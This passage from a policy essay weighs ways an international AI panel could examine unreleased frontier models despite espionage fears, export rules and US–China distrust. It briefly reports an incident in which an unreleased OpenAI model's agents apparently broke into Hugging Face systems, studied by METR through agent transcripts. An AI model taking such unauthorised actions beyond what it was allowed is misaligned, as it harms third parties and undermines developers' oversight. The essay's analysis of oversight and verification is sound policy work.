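But the panel could not count on receiving such evidence. OpenAI invited METR after a public embarrassment and did not have to. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. If developers agreed, a panel would receive evidence more regularly and could compare one company's failures with another's.

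### Four ways for a panel to learn more

A panel could obtain evidence about unreleased models in four main ways:

| Arrangement | What could leak through the panel | What the panel must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| National institutes test and pass on conclusions | The conclusion itself | The institute's skill and honesty, and its government's choice of what to release |
| A vetted subgroup sees more than the rest | Everything the subgroup sees, though through fewer people | The subgroup's judgement |
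| Members read on the developer's premises | Whatever they remember or note down | That the records are genuine and complete |
| Each country's experts test its own models by a common method | The method and the scores | That every country tests its own models equally hard |

National institutes could share their conclusions with a multinational panel without anyone needing new access, because the institutes' staff have already seen the model. The UN panel came close to proposing this in July, when it called for trusted evaluation organisations to have deeper access. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for private auditors, who would publish a summary while company boards and sometimes regulators received the full report.

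The difficulty is that members would not believe the same institute to the same degree. Suppose that they all think there is a 30% chance that an unreleased American model can carry out a certain attack, and CAISI reports that it can't. Let s be the probability that CAISI would say so even if the model could, because it had missed the ability or wanted to hide it. If CAISI never raises a false alarm, the remaining probability of danger is 0.3s/(0.3s + 0.7). An American member who puts s at 10% is left with 4%. A Chinese member who puts it at 50% is left with 18%, which is still worrying. (All these figures are invented.)

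If AISI independently confirmed the result, and the Chinese member had no more trust in AISI than in CAISI, the figure would fall to about 10%. But the two institutes share methods and sometimes test together, so the real drop would be smaller.

A report that the model *can* carry out the attack would convince both members in this example, because governments seldom gain by calling their own companies' products dangerous, unless they want to intimidate a rival. But a rival would also learn the most about American abilities from this finding. Governments can most comfortably release the conclusions that rivals have least reason to believe.

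**A vetted subgroup.** Brundage and colleagues borrow from other industries the idea of having part of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. In company mergers, a "clean team" sees a competitor's secrets but stays out of business decisions in which it could use them. The UN panel can already form working groups, so it would need a confidentiality procedure more than a new mandate. Panel members from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Sberbank could not join a clean team for a rival developer's model. Anyone who did join might have to avoid related commercial work for a time, which is a lot to ask of unpaid experts.

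Export rules would also affect who could take part. An American developer could show controlled technology to the two American members without a licence. But those two would face the same distrust as CAISI when reporting to their 38 colleagues, and they would have no laboratory. Experts from countries acceptable to both Washington and Beijing would be more convincing, but the developer would have to seek any licences needed to give them access.

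Brundage and colleagues think the most demanding audits might one day verify cooperation between the US and China, but they consider such audits infeasible until late 2027 at the earliest. These audits might need auditors from several jurisdictions and with security clearances. Money and effort may well overcome the technical obstacles, but clearance is a political obstacle, because neither government is likely to clear the other's citizens.

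Brundage and colleagues also propose having visitors read material on the host's premises, using monitored devices that the host issues. When METR visited OpenAI, its visitors saw far more than they could publish, and OpenAI checked the text before it came out. A panel might not be able to accept such a check, since its findings are supposed to be free from outside approval. It could instead let the host remove trade secrets but not conclusions, and have a neutral referee settle disputes.

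Time would be a greater problem. The agents' messages often mentioned "PHASEONE", which METR at first thought was a project stage. It learned only on its third visit that PHASEONE was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Specialists familiar with this kind of material needed three visits to find that out, so a panel on a single three-day visit could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

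A panel may also have too much evidence to read by hand. At an hour per transcript, which is probably too little, three people sharing METR's 1,300 transcripts would each need almost 11 working weeks. METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and OpenAI provided free computing credits and unusually high usage limits. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. A panel in this position would probably have to use the host's models to analyze evidence about those same models. It could reduce the danger of relying on them by checking a random sample by hand.

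Reading on the premises is also the arrangement most exposed to the deemed-export rule, which covers a foreign visitor's reading there. On-site reading is more realistic for members with the right nationality or a licence, and for records of what a model did, which reveal less about how the developer built it.

Under a common method, American experts would test American models, Chinese experts would test Chinese ones, and the panel would write the procedure and compare the scores. No expert would enter a foreign facility, so most of the export problems would disappear. The software that the institutes' network used for its pilot is a practical starting point. Bucknall and colleagues judge shared procedures easier for rivals than joint testing, though they do not propose this arrangement for a panel. They also warn that governments and companies use standard-setting to advance their own interests,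 so panel members might argue for tests on which their country's models look safe.

The procedure would have to be specific. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. A team that allows one attempt per task will report 10%, while a team that allows ten and counts any success will report 65%. The procedure must also specify the software tools, the time and the amount of fine-tuning. But each side keeps its best methods for eliciting a model's abilities secret, so the common procedure would include only methods that both were willing to reveal. The scores would therefore be a minimum, and an attacker with better methods might get more out of the model.

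A country could still test its own models half-heartedly. The panel could ask all the teams to test the same published model first and compare their scores. This would expose incompetence, but a team could work hard on the shared model and less hard on its own country's models. Outside checks would catch more half-hearted testing in China than in the US, because many leading Chinese developers publish their weights. CAISI tested DeepSeek's published models in 2025 without needing the company's permission. Chinese experts cannot check an American institute's report on a closed model this way.

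## What Washington and Beijing have said and done

None of these arrangements can last if either the American or the Chinese government opposes it. Neither government is known to have taken a public position on giving a panel deep access. But in 2026 both made statements when the UN appointed its panel, discussed AI with each other at three summits, and imposed or considered limits on foreigners' use of their countries' best models.

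### The vote on the UN panel

The General Assembly could have appointed the 40 panel members without a vote, but the US asked for a recorded one. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote.

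Speaking "with sovereignty in mind," the American delegate called the panel and a related forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an overreach of the UN's mandate. She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

Ukraine joined a European Union statement welcoming the new panel, but had "serious reservations" about one member, the Russian nominee. Its delegate said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and might therefore have a conflict of interest.

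In the UN's summary of the meeting, no delegate mentions espionage, leaks or stolen models. Both objections came close to the subject, since a government that distrusts a nominee's links with the Russian state has reason to worry about what he might pass on, and a technology that determines the outcome of strategic competition is worth stealing. But the omission is weak evidence of how much governments fear espionage, because nobody had proposed to show the panel anything secret and no delegate asked for access to models. China asked the panel to make capacity-building (help for countries with less expertise) a "core issue". The UK asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

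### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). The Chinese government said it also wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, while the US saw them as a matter of national security and risk management.

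The next agreement to talk came two years later, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, noted that trade negotiators from both countries were now mainly in charge of the subject. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, urged both governments to send technical experts along with senior officials, partly because the Geneva meeting had stalled. Such experts would get more done, but they could also reveal more technical information than trade officials could.

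On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The talks did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

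Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote as the summit closed that it had produced no formal AI agreement. That night the White House announced that the two countries had set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and would create a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed both points the next day. The two texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces, are almost identical, but the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one to "AI". The White House had said that both sides would adopt the new term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Berkowitz adds that neither side had explained which incidents would be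 serious enough to report.

The summit added no restrictions on AI development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the US to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What an alert would give away

Sending an incident alert discloses information. If the alert channel had existed in July, an American warning about the Hugging Face breach would have revealed to Beijing that an unreleased OpenAI model could break into another company's systems. The US proposed the channel anyway. Alerts are much easier for a government to accept than a panel's visit, because it can decide what to say in each alert but can't be sure what a visitor will notice.

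Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the two countries can set up such a system before they trust each other, as long as they recognise that both are vulnerable. He suggested that they name contact points, agree on how to classify incidents and write emergency procedures. But earlier hotlines had a poor record. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not get through to their Chinese counterparts.

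The system would also depend on laboratories policing themselves, because a government can pass on only what it knows and most testing of frontier models in the US is voluntary. Lim and Kok point out that the proposal gave the private sector no role. A company might also be slower to report an embarrassing incident to its own government if it expected that government to tell China.

By mid-November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

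### The Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. This is the part of the talks closest to a panel's work. The exchange would reveal more if the two governments shared their methods for eliciting dangerous abilities as well as their reporting formats. It is unclear whether the exchange has begun.

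Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. The military promise doesn't require either side to open anything to inspection, so it is easy to make, but neither side can check whether the other is keeping it.

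Bessent also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

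The AI talks continued despite a spying scandal. The New York Times had reported that the then chief executive of a US technology company had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation a smear, and the company said its board had no reason to think it had lost any secrets. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi did not discuss the matter.

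### Who gains from talking

Some former American officials value the talks partly as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talks show Americans where China is going with AI, how it is getting there, and where it succeeds or fails. She asked whether the US wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

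The good reason she gives for Washington to talk is an equally good reason for Beijing to be careful. If American officials look for weaknesses to exploit in diplomatic talks, a Chinese developer has to assume that they would also ask an American panel member what he had seen in its laboratory. The developer would have no way of knowing whether he refused to answer.

Opponents of talks argue that they help Beijing, because the country that is behind has more to learn. Beijing could also use the talks to press for looser export controls. It complained about the controls in Geneva, and the Fudan University analysis predicted that they would come up in the new round. MacCarthy and Schonander favour talks but would exclude export controls, policy on open-source models and access to American models. They recommend a modest exchange of technical practices, limited to shared risks such as cyberattacks,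 weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems.

So far Beijing has gained little on export controls. The US kept them out of the September meeting and tightened them in November. Outsiders can less easily judge whether either side has learned anything valuable, since both would have reason to keep it secret. The stronger form of the objection is that if the dialogue later moves from general practices to detailed test methods, the country with the more capable models will usually have more to lose.

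### China's own secrets

Chinese officials also worry about losing AI secrets, though American debates about leaks usually treat China as the thief. Citing three unnamed sources, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai between early June and early July 2026 about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). The discussions covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones. Officials also talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law.

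Neither the ministry nor the companies responded to Reuters. The sources did not know whether or when the restrictions would take effect, and said they might apply only to future models. A group of Chinese legal experts had proposed one possible scheme in May. Under it, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would be withheld from public release or kept inside China. The proposal appeared in a journal of the Supreme People's Court but is not government policy.

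Two of the sources told Reuters that the Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model to attack weaknesses in Chinese software. Beijing had also taken steps to keep technology, companies and people in the country. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and investigated whether Manus and other firms that had moved abroad had broken export laws. Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, starting on 10 July, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

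METR needed AI agents to read the OpenAI transcripts, and a panel visiting Alibaba would need similar help. Alibaba's ban on its own programmers using an American AI tool suggests it would not let visitors use one on its internal records. The panel would probably have to use Chinese models, which its American members might not trust.

The accusations of theft also make cooperation harder. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models in "malicious campaigns", probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless, according to Lim and Kok. Over the summer, Chinese state media and commentators had argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was winning, and that further restrictions would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026). Neither argument shows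 whether the distillation took place. George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, thought the two governments might discuss distillation at a later meeting, once they had built some trust.

### Would Beijing admit a panel with American members?

The answer probably depends on what the panel asked to see. It could examine models whose weights are already public without requesting access. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, so China is more open than the US in this respect, though the July discussions could change that for future models.

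Access to unreleased models would be much harder to arrange. Chinese officials are considering whether foreigners should be allowed even to use such models, so they are unlikely to let an American scientist look inside one. If leaks became a national security offence, a Chinese engineer who said too much to a visitor could face serious charges. Even if officials approved a visit, the company's staff might prefer to say nothing.

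Training data and logs would be the most difficult to share because they might show whether a company had trained its model on answers from Claude or ChatGPT. A company that had done this would have to refuse access, and would probably cite security. An innocent company could clear its name by letting the panel look, but it would also reveal where its data came from, which is one of its main trade secrets. It might instead let a few experts from neutral countries search the data for American models' outputs and report only what they found. A clean result would not completely rule out distillation, because the company could have removed the incriminating files.

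China's support for the UN is consistent with this caution. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety at the November summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But a UN panel that summarises published research and helps developing countries does not require China to reveal any secrets. China's support would mean more if a Chinese developer gave the panel access to an unreleased model, but none is known to have offered.

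### Is espionage the deciding objection?

Panels may lack deep access because governments fear espionage, in which case better safeguards could change their minds. Or governments may object to international oversight for other reasons, such as sovereignty or a dislike of regulation, and treat espionage as one argument among several. Safeguards would then make little difference.

For the US, the vote in February fits the second explanation better. The American delegate at the UN objected to a panel that reads published research, so even a guarantee of perfect secrecy would not have answered her. Trump's speech in Shenzhen also fits that explanation, though reports differ on one important word. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) says he opposes "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci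 düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a Turkish report on the same speech, has "globalist" instead of "robust". In the first version he objects to strict rules of any kind, and in the second to international ones. An advisory panel does not regulate anyone, but the delegate did not make that distinction.

Other American actions fit the fear of espionage. The administration that ordered foreigners cut off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse American models. It lifted the controls on Fable after new safeguards were in place, but in July Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations. The Fable decision is the best evidence that safeguards can change American policy, although it concerned customers using a model, not experts examining its internals. American companies also let the British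 institute test unreleased models, so neither they nor their government rejects every foreign examiner.

China's position looks like the reverse of Washington's. China wants the UN to have a leading role in governing AI, so it can hardly object to international bodies in principle, and its officials have talked explicitly about leaks. Fear of losing secrets is therefore more likely to be decisive in Beijing than in Washington. But the panel has not asked to see China's models, so China has never had to choose between supporting the UN and protecting them. If the panel did ask, China might object on grounds of sovereignty.

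The panel may lack access in both countries largely because it has no right to it and because companies have commercial reasons to refuse any outsider. No government or company is known to have turned down a request from the panel. Its lack of access is therefore weak evidence of either government's motives.

A few requests could provide better evidence:

| Situation | If fear of espionage decides | If wider objections decide | What has happened |
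|---|---|---|---|
| An international panel reads only published research | No objection | Objection | The US voted against the UN panel |
| An ally's institute tests unreleased models | Acceptance | Reluctance | American companies work with the UK institute |
| A panel asks for deep access to a model the developer has replaced | Acceptance | Refusal | No known request |
| A panel asks for a few yes-or-no results from a secure enclave | Acceptance | Refusal | No known request |
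| A panel offers to send only members from countries the host trusts | Acceptance | Refusal | No known offer |

The second situation makes it harder to tell the explanations apart than the others do. A government might welcome an ally's institute because it trusts the staff, or because the arrangement is voluntary and excludes the UN. The last three are better tests because they reduce the risk of a leak while keeping the international body. Even then, a company could refuse for an unrelated reason, such as having no staff to spare for visitors, so a panel would learn more by making the same request to several developers in both countries.

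How developers treat their own employees is another clue to whether they really fear espionage. A company that does should limit what its engineers can copy and screen the contractors who test its models, since insiders have caused more of the known leaks than assessors have. If it spends little on these precautions but cites espionage when a panel asks to visit, it is probably using espionage as a convenient argument. Private government records would be better evidence, but historians may have to wait decades for them.
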